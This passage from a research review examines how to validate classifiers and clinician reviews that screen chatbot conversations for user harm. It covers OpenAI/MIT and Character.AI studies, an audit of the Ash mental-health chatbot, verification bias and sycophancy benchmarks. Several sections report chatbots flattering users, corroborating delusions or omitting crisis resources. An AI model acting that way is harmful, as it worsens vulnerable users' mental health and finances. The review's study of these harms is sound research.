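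The study's best model for predicting who had scored 10 or more (AUROC 0.591) counted the kinds of words in users' own messages, such as pronouns and words about anxiety, and did not use sycophancy scores. Its sensitivity of 49% and specificity of 68% give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. The probability that a participant had scored 10 or more rose from 25% to 34% if the model flagged them and fell to 21% if it did not. If the condition affected only 1% of users, a flag would raise the probability to about 1.5%.

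Depression is also different from harm caused by the assistant. Someone who lost their savings after months of flattering business advice might still score 4 on the PHQ-8, below the usual cutoff of 10 for depression.

The questionnaire also covers only two weeks, whereas most participants' histories covered many months, so Sehgal and colleagues repeated the comparisons of topics and wording with conversations from the last 90, 60, 30 and 14 days. In the 14-day window, the share of conversations about mental health was still about twice as high among participants with more symptoms (6.7% compared with 3.2%), but the differences in pronouns and absolutist words such as "always" were no longer statistically reliable. The median participant had only seven conversations in that window. The researchers didn't repeat the sycophancy comparison or the prediction for the shorter periods, so recent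 sycophancy could still be linked to recent symptoms.

### OpenAI's classifiers and users' own accounts

OpenAI can link questionnaires to conversations without asking users to donate their logs. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers for emotional cues. Five check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence on the model. If one of these detects a sign, some of the other 20 check for details, such as a user expressing affection or the assistant using a pet name. Most of the classifiers concern emotional closeness, which can occur without sycophancy. The researchers tested each classifier on "a small set of internal conversation examples" and present the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise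 classifications of individual conversations.

The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million spoken conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. They compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Even among about 6,000 power users, most almost never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. This concentration is encouraging for screening, because a signal spread evenly across users could not pick anyone out. But the few people who trigger the classifiers this often could be in trouble, or they could be enjoying a long romantic role-play.

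The researchers also showed users a short survey on the ChatGPT website and received 4,076 responses. They could compare survey answers with classifier results for about 400 people who mostly spoke English to ChatGPT. People who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" more often triggered the five broad classifiers and the classifiers for affection, support-seeking and treating the model as human. People whose conversations had more emotional cues were also more likely to report distress when the model changed.

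These results are evidence of criterion validity for emotional closeness, because what users reported agrees with what the classifiers found in their conversations. They are much weaker evidence about harm, since a person can consider ChatGPT a friend and be no worse off. The respondents also chose to fill in a pop-up on the website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

### The four-week trial

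The same project included a randomized trial with better measures of how people were doing. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants agreed to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. They measured four outcomes:

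| Outcome | Questionnaire | First measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | Start of the study |
| Socializing with other people | LSNS-6 | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use of ChatGPT | PCUS | End of week 1 |

When Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on the trial's 31,857 conversations, participants who had been lonelier at the start triggered them more often, as did those who had socialized less. There was no similar pattern for participants' initial levels of dependence or problematic use. This is a bad sign, because the classifiers include one for dependence and one for problematic use. They seem to have identified lonely people more readily than people who had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT.

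The trial was a hard test for the classifiers. Many participants did little more than the required five minutes a day. Participants assigned to discuss personal topics also triggered the classifiers more often, so part of the variation in the results came from the random assignment rather than the participants' own habits.

Time spent with ChatGPT was more informative. The participants who used it most reported less socializing, more dependence and more problematic use by the end, and they also triggered the classifiers more often. This doesn't show that the classifiers track dependence, because two measures can both rise with usage without rising with each other. For example, if both had a correlation of 0.3 with usage, their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.82 to 1.

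A classifier also has to improve on predictions based on usage alone, since a company already knows how long each person spends on its service without reading their conversations. Psychologists call the accuracy that a new measure adds to existing ones *incremental validity*. A classifier that mainly finds heavy users has none, and it considerably reduces users' privacy. Usage itself is a weak predictor. Its correlation with the change in socializing is −0.22, so it explains less than 5% of the variation.

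On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the four weeks but socialized less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change. The trial randomized voice and topic, so it can't isolate the effect of sycophancy. Other experiments have varied sycophancy directly.

### Donated chats from Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. They measured well-being with a six-item scale covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. They compared people who used the chatbots for companionship with those who used them for other reasons, such as entertainment.

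The number of companionship users depended heavily on how the researchers counted them. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with the chatbots in words such as "friend" or "partner". A third measure came from 4,664 chat sessions that 237 participants donated. One language model summarized each session and another classified the summary. Three people then checked a sample and agreed with the classifications 93% of the time, although they judged the model's answers instead of labelling the sessions from scratch.

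All three measures went with lower well-being among people who used the chatbots equally intensively:

| Measure of companionship | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use | −0.48 | −0.70 to −0.25 |
| Description of the relationship | −0.32 | −0.47 to −0.17 |
| Share of donated sessions | −0.27 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

The paper calls these coefficients standardized, but the other figures suggest that well-being was kept on its original seven-point scale. If so, people who came mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on it than the others.

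The result for donated sessions is the most relevant to screening, because a company could calculate that measure from its logs. The standard deviation of the well-being scale appears to be about 1.3 points, so −0.27 corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.2. If a company flagged the tenth of users with the largest share of companionship sessions, about 17% of them would be among the tenth with the lowest well-being, compared with 10% of users picked at random. This assumes that both measures follow bell curves.

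Even that may not hold for users in general. Only 21% of the participants donated chats, and donating required a browser extension. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results to account for it. This can reduce the bias from who donated, if the model of donation is right. But participants also chose which chats to donate, and the correction can't account for that. If some left out their most embarrassing conversations, the data would be missing the ones that are most important for a screen to recognize.

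Role-play also complicates the measure. Among donors who said they used the chatbot mainly for entertainment, about 80% had conversations involving emotional support and 79% had romantic ones. Some may have wanted companionship without saying so, and others may just have liked romantic stories.

### Separating harm from prior vulnerability

Almost all the evidence so far is concurrent, and a concurrent link can arise even if an assistant harms nobody.

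Suppose 20% of users are lonely, and a classifier flags half of them but only a tenth of everyone else because lonely people write more emotional messages. Suppose also that 40% of lonely users are depressed, compared with 10% of the others, and that the assistant has no effect on either group. About 27% of flagged users will then be depressed, compared with 14% of unflagged users. A company could correctly report that flagged users are about twice as likely to be depressed, even though the classifier only found people who were already vulnerable.

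A predictive test, which uses a later outcome, is better. But it can mislead in the same way if researchers measure the outcome only once, because people who are depressed today are more likely than others to be depressed next year. Researchers also need to measure it at the start, then check whether flagged users end up worse off than unflagged users who started at the same level.

Following only the flagged users doesn't work, because people with extreme scores tend to have more typical ones the next time, a pattern called regression to the mean. Phang and colleagues suspect this explains why participants who socialized least at the start of their trial tended to socialize more by the end, while the most sociable tended to socialize less. A company that followed only users in distress would probably see many of them improve, even if the assistant hadn't helped.

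For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys covered well-being, intensity of use, companionship and self-disclosure. They collected no chat logs, so the study tests whether users' own reports predict later well-being. If those reports predict little, a score computed from transcripts may not predict it well either.

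The three kinds of engagement at the start predicted little about well-being a year later. After the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later use, none had a statistically significant direct link to later well-being (the coefficients were −0.03 or −0.04). Each also had a small indirect link of −0.02 to −0.03, because people who engaged more at the start tended to engage more at the end, and higher engagement at the end went with lower well-being. If the direct and indirect links are added together, a person one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start would score about 0.06 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later.

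The researchers measured later engagement and later well-being in the same survey, so the indirect links also rest on measurements taken at the same time. Chatbot use may have made people unhappy, or people who were already unhappy may have kept using chatbots. To test how much the timing mattered, they replaced the later engagement score with weighted combinations of the earlier and later scores. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier score.

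The same problem affects the explanation that chatbots displace time with other people. Participants who engaged more with chatbots at the end of the study spent less time with others in person, and these participants had lower well-being. All three measures came from the final survey, and a person who is becoming depressed might see friends less and talk to chatbots more.

Many participants also dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. People one standard deviation higher in initial intensity had about 37% lower odds of returning, so the study lost many of the users most relevant to dependence. People with lower initial well-being were more likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among all 1,182 participants in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second, so the drop doesn't show that individuals became less satisfied. The researchers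 again used a Heckman correction, which can't remove bias from unmeasured differences.

Testing transcripts in this way would require questionnaires before and after a period of logged use, and a very large sample. If serious harm affects 0.15% of users, a group the size of Sehgal and colleagues' would contain about one case. Finding 100 cases would take about 67,000 people, or fewer if the researchers recruited heavy users. Even if the transcripts predicted harm, that wouldn't prove the chatbot caused it, because a divorce, for example, might lead someone both to confide in a chatbot and to become depressed.

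### What the dependence questionnaires measure

Researchers don't agree on how to measure harmful reliance, though it may seem a better criterion than depression because it concerns the user's relationship with the assistant. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others defined dependence as milder. The review sorts the definitions into compulsive use, handing over one's thinking to AI, and emotional dependence. These can overlap, but detecting a student who lets ChatGPT write every essay requires a different screen from detecting a widower who talks to it all night.

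Nearly all the studies were surveys, and they mostly used scales the researchers developed themselves, in the same study or an earlier one. More than half of the studies recruited students. Dagnino and colleagues call for validated scales designed for AI and for more studies that follow people over time.

A scale can measure the wrong thing even if people answer its items consistently. Researchers often cite this consistency in support of a new scale, usually as Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to the items rise and fall together. The Character.AI studies used a seven-item intensity scale with an alpha of 0.86 in the first survey. Its items cover time spent chatting and whether the person would feel out of touch without the chatbots, which could be signs of dependence, but also whether the person is proud to tell people about using them. In the first study, people with higher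 intensity scores reported better well-being. A company that used this scale to measure harmful reliance might therefore validate a screen that flags satisfied users instead of harmed ones.

Scales borrowed from other fields have their own problems. The OpenAI and MIT trial measured emotional dependence with the ADS-9, which psychologists developed to study dependence on other people. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* identifies at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. It warns against calling intensive or habitual use an addiction without convincing evidence of impaired control and negative consequences. A programmer who uses ChatGPT all day and would struggle without it might score high on some items in these scales, as might someone who has stopped seeing their friends.

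*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, that compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with strict psychological definitions of attachment and problematic use. The studies showed that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but did not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct addiction. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated. Problematic use requires losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm.

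That conclusion reflects a lack of evidence and doesn't rule out that some people are addicted. The review covers few studies and isn't exhaustive, partly because the original records of its database search were lost.

Other researchers take the possibility of addiction more seriously. In the viewpoint article *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) draw on emerging clinical observations to propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioral addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the grief, anger and distress of users when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, and compares their reaction to withdrawal. The reaction is evidence that the feature mattered to them, but distress at a loss doesn't by itself show addiction,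 since people also grieve out of affection, as when a friend moves away.

Researchers can validate a screen without deciding whether "addiction" is the right word. They could ask users whether they have tried and failed to cut down, lost sleep or work, or withdrawn from people they used to see, and check the answers with a friend or relative if the user agrees. Those questions would miss harm that doesn't involve dependence, such as when someone uses an assistant for one week, quits a job on its advice and never uses it again.

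## Clinician review of flagged and unflagged conversations

A questionnaire shows only what users notice and are willing to report. Clinicians may recognize trouble that a user doesn't, so researchers have also asked them to read conversations and decide which ones are true cases. Clinicians who read only flagged conversations can tell how often a flag is right. They also have to read unflagged conversations to learn how many cases the screen missed, and when cases are rare, almost none of those conversations will be cases.

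### An audit of a mental-health chatbot

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports clinician reviews of both flagged and unflagged conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth had research funding from it, so most of the team had an interest in a good result. The team looked for talk of suicide or self-harm, but researchers could use the same design to look for harm from sycophancy.

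Ash has two ways of handling risk. The chatbot can give the user a crisis hotline. Separately, a classifier monitors the user's messages without access to the chatbot's replies. A fast model flags possibly relevant messages, and a slower language model confirms or rejects them. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

For the audit, the researchers drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. An LLM annotator labelled each conversation four times, and clinicians read the conversations that the annotator had flagged but the classifier had not. In September, a conversation counted as flagged if the annotator flagged it even once. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December a conversation needed three flags.

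| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flags required, out of four | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations the annotator flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The stricter rule raised the share of reviewed conversations that clinicians confirmed from 16% to 51%.

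The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the annotator flagged. But clinicians found no suicidal or self-harm content in 264 of those 800, and including them makes failures look rarer. Of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, Ash gave no crisis resources in 3, or 3.75%. These three aren't necessarily cases of harm, because the audit measures whether Ash followed a protocol, which is easier to establish than how the user fared. In one of them, Ash calmed the user without mentioning a hotline, and the user left feedback saying that the urge to self-harm had gone away.

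Clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing what the annotator or the classifier had decided. They found suicidal or self-harm content in six. The annotator, using the December rule, performed as follows against their verdicts:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 6 of 6 (100%) | 54% to 100% |
| Specificity | 589 of 594 (99.2%) | 98.1% to 99.7% |
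| PPV | 6 of 11 (55%) | 23% to 83% |

The paper gives no interval for the PPV, so the one in the table was calculated with the method the paper used for the other two. The interval is wide, but the PPV was measured on an ordinary sample of a service's conversations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI provided such a PPV for its scan. This PPV wouldn't carry over to a general-purpose assistant. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 0.15%, it would be about 15%.

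The audit did not send clinicians the 456 conversations that both the annotator and the classifier flagged, but the random sample suggests that most of these were not true cases. If 1% of all 20,000 conversations are true cases, there are about 200. Clinicians found 80 among those the classifier missed, which leaves at most 120 among the 456. The classifier would then have missed at least 40% of cases. If all 456 were true cases, it would have missed as few as 15%, but the random sample of 600 should then have contained about 16 cases, and it contained six, so agreement between two automated systems is a poor substitute for having someone read the conversations.

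### What zero failures can establish

Ash gave crisis resources in all six cases in the random sample, so the clinicians found no failures in the 600 conversations. The *rule of three* estimates how common an event could be when a sample contains none. If a share p of conversations are failures, the chance of drawing n conversations with no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. With 600 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, or 100 failures in 20,000, although the audit found only three.

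That limit applies to all conversations, about 99% of which had no suicidal or self-harm content. The random sample has only six conversations in which users did bring up suicide or self-harm, too few to estimate precisely how often Ash fails those users. Ash succeeded in all six, which gives the same interval as the sensitivity in the table, so it could fail in as many as 46% of such conversations.

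Stamatis and colleagues also adjust for failures that the annotator might have missed by dividing the three known failures by the lowest plausible sensitivity, 54%, which gives about 5.5. This assumes that Ash is as reliable in the conversations that the annotator misses as in those it catches. The assumption is doubtful, because indirect wording that escapes one language model may escape another. In their own example, however, Ash understood messages that the classifier missed. A user had set up a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colors for the level of risk. Later messages that used only the code didn't trigger the classifier, but Ash recognized what they meant and gave crisis resources.

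### Counting the cases that nobody flagged

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and clinicians read all 1,000 and confirm harm in 400. If they read no unflagged conversations, they know of no missed cases, so the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 100%.

Now suppose the clinicians also read 2,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find one case. That case represents about 500 cases among all the unflagged conversations, so the classifier's estimated sensitivity is 400 out of 900, or 44%. Counting only the conversations the clinicians read would give 400 out of 401, or 99.8%.

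*Verification bias* arises when clinicians review a larger share of flagged conversations than of unflagged ones, and sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the reviewed conversations without correcting for this. It makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. In the example, the clinicians read 2,599 conversations that were not cases. The classifier had flagged 600 of them, which gives an apparent specificity of 77%. Across the full million conversations, the specificity is 99.94%.

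Weighting the sample removes the bias but leaves the estimate very uncertain. Finding one case in 2,000 is compatible with 13 to about 2,780 missed cases among the 999,000, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 13% to 97%. The estimate would have been 100% if the clinicians had happened to find no cases, and 29% if they had found two.

Medical researchers have published estimates that are just as fragile. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, re-examined a study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination, and the corrected sensitivity was 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test and the true AUROC was 0.75. In 95% of the simulations,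 the corrected value fell between 0.58 and 0.86, a range about as wide as a study of 100 people would give if all of them had the definitive test.

### Reading more where misses are likely

Clinicians can find missed cases faster when the classifier produces a score, because these cases are more likely to score just below the cut-off than far below it. In *two-phase sampling*, the classifier scores every conversation, and clinicians then read a larger share of those with higher scores. Each conversation they read is weighted by the number of conversations it represents.

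Suppose that 9,000 of the unflagged conversations in the example scored just below the cut-off. Clinicians read 1,000 of them and find 50 cases. Each stands for nine conversations, which makes 450 missed cases. They read another 1,000 from the remaining 990,000 and find none. The estimated sensitivity is now 47%, close to the earlier figure, but the range is narrower:

| Unflagged conversations read | Plausible range for sensitivity |
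|---|---|
| 2,000 chosen at random | 13% to 97% |
| 2,000 chosen by score | 10% to 54% |
| 21,000 chosen at random | 31% to 64% |
| 21,000 chosen by score | 35% to 54% |

The third row assumes that the clinicians find ten cases. The last row assumes that they read 20,000 of the low-scoring conversations, again finding no cases. The ranges for sampling by score are slightly wider than necessary because they add the limits for the two groups.

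Sampling by score lowers the upper end of the sensitivity range almost immediately because clinicians find many missed cases. The lower end depends on the very large low-scoring group, which could still contain up to 2,970 cases even if clinicians find none in 1,000 conversations. The usual standard error formula understates this uncertainty because it adds nothing for a group in which clinicians found no cases. A company that wants to rule out very low sensitivity therefore has to pay clinicians to read many low-scoring conversations that contain no cases.

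*Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* applied this kind of weighting to a cervical screening program in India. Every woman had three screening tests, and the researchers randomly selected some of those with negative results for further examination. They had tissue results for 670 women and weighted these results to represent all 2,331, with separate weights for each combination of screening results.

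The basic method works only if the test result alone determines who gets checked. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) develops newer corrections that rely on the same assumption. The assumption is likely to fail for chat logs, since users often have to consent before anyone reads them, and weighting by score can't correct for who refuses.

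### How far clinicians agree

All these calculations treat the clinicians' verdicts as correct. In the Ash audit, the first two reviewers agreed on 97% of the conversations they reviewed, but their question was fairly concrete.

Three psychiatrists agreed far less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Using the same instructions, they rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. Their intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they disagreed because their clinical philosophies differed. One put safety first, another valued keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. An average of their scores would not reflect any of these views.

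*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement with a different procedure. Six clinicians from Spring Health, a mental-health company that also employs all the authors, trained together on a form with 30 specific items. Three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had taken part. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for more than two raters. An LLM annotator using the same form reached 0.81 against their consensus.

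The form probably explains much of the difference. Clinicians can easily agree on whether a chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, even if they would disagree about how well it handled the conversation. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Six clinicians, some still in training, rated 151 transcripts of simulated conversations. Pairs of them gave the same answer 89.4% of the time overall, but only 65.7% of the time when they rated the severity of a suicide risk, a judgment that any screen for users in danger depends on.

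In both studies, the LLM annotator agreed with the clinicians' consensus more often than the clinicians agreed with each other (94.2% of the time in K-Bench). This doesn't show that the annotator is better than a clinician, because a consensus cancels out some individual mistakes. A single clinician would also tend to agree with the consensus more often than with a colleague.

The work closest to sycophancy concerns psychosis, but its human labels don't come from clinicians. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, consulted psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about replies to users with delusions or hallucinations. Two people without clinical training then applied the questions to 64 replies and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. Three LLM annotators had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the agreed human labels, and their majority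 vote had a kappa of 0.74. The vote matched the human labels best on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help (0.97) and worst on whether it embellished the delusion (0.34), which is the more relevant question for sycophancy.

On one of the seven questions, Reese and colleagues count a reply against the model if it challenges or questions the delusion, because a challenge may lead the user to look for more evidence. On Anthropic's scale, an assistant that corrects a misunderstanding has no potential to distort reality. Because the definitions differ, the same reply could fail the first test and pass the second, even if the raters in each study agreed perfectly.

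### When the reviewer reads the same text

A reference standard should be independent of the test it checks. *Incorporation bias* arises when the test's result contributes to the reference verdict. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* gives the example of checking whether a hand X-ray can predict the need for surgery. The surgeons use the same X-ray to decide whether to operate, so it will seem more accurate than it is.

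In chat screening, this happens openly if reviewers see the classifier's score. A closely related problem remains even if they don't, because the reviewer and the classifier read the same transcript. Both may mistake convincing fiction for a crisis or miss trouble that the user hides, and the study then counts their shared errors as correct answers.

An example from dentistry suggests how large the effect can be. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation at the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image or its origin was unclear. Yet a single digital X-ray shows only about 27% of the lesions found by examining the tissue. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with people reading the same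 images, but 47.9% when compared with blinded readings of a three-dimensional scan. The review presents these two figures as an illustration, and other differences between the evaluations may explain part of the gap.

A transcript may show only some of the harm. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, chatbot use can lead to lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people even when no message is overtly unsafe.

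In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately five language models could predict psychiatric diagnoses from transcripts of interviews with 555 people about stressful experiences. The interviewers didn't ask about psychiatric symptoms. The diagnoses came from a separate structured interview, the SCID, with a trained clinician. The models' accuracies ranged from 49% to 86%.

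Even the best of these results is weak. GPT-4.1 Mini was 86% accurate for depression, but only 14.6% of participants had it, so answering no for everyone would have been 85% accurate. The same model was the most accurate of the five for anxiety disorders at 72%, slightly below the 73% from always answering no. When GPT-4.1 Mini missed an anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, its explanation often mentioned symptoms alongside signs that the person was coping or had support. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but they suggest that a screen could overlook people who describe their troubles calmly.

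### What psychiatric records can supply

Health records also provide evidence from outside the chat. Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric records in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the records covered nearly 54,000 patients and that chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for 38 of them. According to PsyPost, the search found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms.

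The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, but this figure doesn't measure how common the harm is. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the records contain only what came up and seemed worth writing down. Østergaard, who led the research, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" and thinks the increase over time is partly due to greater awareness among staff. The number could also be too high, because some of these patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. The researchers say their study doesn't establish causation.

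Psychiatric records can supply much of what transcripts lack. They come from clinicians who have met the patient, and they give diagnoses, dates and hospital admissions, including any from before the person used a chatbot. This history could help researchers tell a first episode of psychosis from a relapse. But the records leave out people who never seek psychiatric care, and they are unlikely to include harm that doesn't make someone ill, such as financial loss.

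They also rarely include the conversation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that some patients tell their clinician that they use a chatbot but not what they shared with it. Even a detailed history may not isolate the chatbot's role. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors in the patient's deterioration. The clinicians suggest asking patients which models they use, how often and for what purpose, and how this use affects their work and relationships. If clinicians asked routinely and some patients agreed to share their logs, researchers could compare a screen's flags with diagnoses made by people who had not seen its scores.

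### Building a better reference standard

A sound reference standard for harm from sycophancy would start with a written case definition that specifies which losses count, how severe they have to be, over what period, and how to handle people who were already ill. Interviewers who don't know the classifier's score would then assess both flagged and unflagged users, ideally before reading any transcript, and would draw on records or a relative's account where the user agrees. A second group could later use the transcripts to judge whether the assistant contributed to any harm.

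The interviewers should use the same methods for everyone. Interviewing flagged users and only rereading the transcripts of unflagged ones would be cheaper, but it causes differential verification bias, in which the standard of proof depends on the test result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this problem in a well-known study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no sign of a clot during follow-up.

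Assessors also need a way to record doubt, such as giving a probability that the person was harmed. Jenniskens and colleagues, in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* (2018), warn that forcing expert panels to give yes-or-no verdicts can bias the measured accuracy of a test.

When a harm is rare, both the screen and the reference standard must be extremely specific. Suppose assessors correctly identify all 1,500 harmed users in a million but also wrongly label 1% of everyone else as harmed. They will count 11,485 cases, and a perfect screen, which flags only the 1,500, will appear to have a sensitivity of 13%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes how to correct for unreliable expert readings using kappa, and finds that uncorrected accuracy figures are too low. Errors that the experts share with the screen make accuracy look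 too high, so researchers need to know where errors come from as well as how many there are.

Medicine has standard tools for reporting and judging such studies. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* summarizes one of them, the STARD checklist, under which authors should define the test and the reference standard, give the timing of both, and include a diagram of how participants moved through the study. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* adds that STARD requires a table of test results against the reference standard, from which readers can calculate any accuracy measure. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* says that a version for AI, STARD-AI, also covers where the data came from, how people labelled them, and fairness.

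Readers use QUADAS to judge whether a study's design could have biased its results. With the latest version, QUADAS-3, they assess each accuracy estimate separately, as *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains. A companion tool, QUADAS-C, covers comparisons between tests. Separate assessment suits the Ash paper because its random sample of 600 has blinded reviewers and complete counts, while its figure of 0.38% comes from a group that the annotator itself selected.

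### Other users and later models

A screen that passes such a test may still be less accurate for some groups. In Zhu and colleagues' study, all five models classified depression more accurately in men than in women. LLaMA 3 had the largest gap, with 89% accuracy for men and 72% for women. Part of this gap could reflect different base rates, because a model that usually answers no will be more accurate in whichever group has less depression. DeepSeek's accuracy for anxiety disorders was 63% for white participants and 48% for others, but GPT-4.1 Mini's was 71% for both. Accuracy showed no consistent pattern by age, although only 40 participants were 65 or older. The youngest age group started at 18, so the study can't show how well the models work for minors.

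There is less evidence about language and culture. Moore and colleagues' logs and Phang and colleagues' survey comparison were entirely or mainly in English, so neither study can show how well its classifiers work in other languages. Translating a validated prompt would not be enough, since people in different cultures may express distress differently. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed partly in how much weight they gave to culture, so a panel in another country might classify the same conversations differently and produce a different reference standard.

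Updating the annotator can change a screen's accuracy even on the same transcripts. Accuracy for anxiety disorders rose from 49% with GPT-4o Mini to 72% with GPT-4.1 Mini, but fell with the newer GPT-5 Mini. By contrast, Bentley and colleagues found that ratings were stable across four LLM annotators. Their form asks about specific behaviors, which may be easier for different models to identify than an unstated diagnosis.

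Vowels and colleagues keep their annotator fixed so that scores for different chatbots remain comparable, but a new assistant can still produce conversations unlike those in the validation sample. During practice ratings, Bentley and colleagues noticed that clinicians were less consistent when a chatbot gave longer, more multifaceted replies. An update that lengthens an assistant's replies could therefore make both the screen and the clinicians checking it less reliable.

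Estimating sensitivity to within about ten percentage points can require 100 cases from each language or age group. At the 1% base rate in the Ash sample, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen conversations per group to find that many, and do so again after a major update. Sampling by score would reduce the reading, but only if the score ranks conversations about as well in that group as in the others.

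## Experiments on users, and whether sycophancy scores predict harm

None of the evidence so far can show that sycophancy caused harm, because the researchers had no control over how sycophantic the assistant was. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to a more or less sycophantic assistant and compare how the two groups fare. Such experiments are slow and rare. Scoring an assistant's replies to prepared prompts is much easier and requires no real users, but a better score is only useful for preventing harm if it means fewer people are worse off.

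### What sycophancy tests score

Researchers have built tests for at least three behaviours. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran one of each kind on the same models:

- *Changed answers under pushback.* SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, then disputes the answers with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which includes a citation. The score is how often the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.
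- *Mirrored opinions.* A test by Perez and colleagues describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language-technology research. The score is how often it picks the user's side.
- *Protection of the user's self-image.* ELEPHANT uses requests for advice. An LLM annotator checks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the situation.

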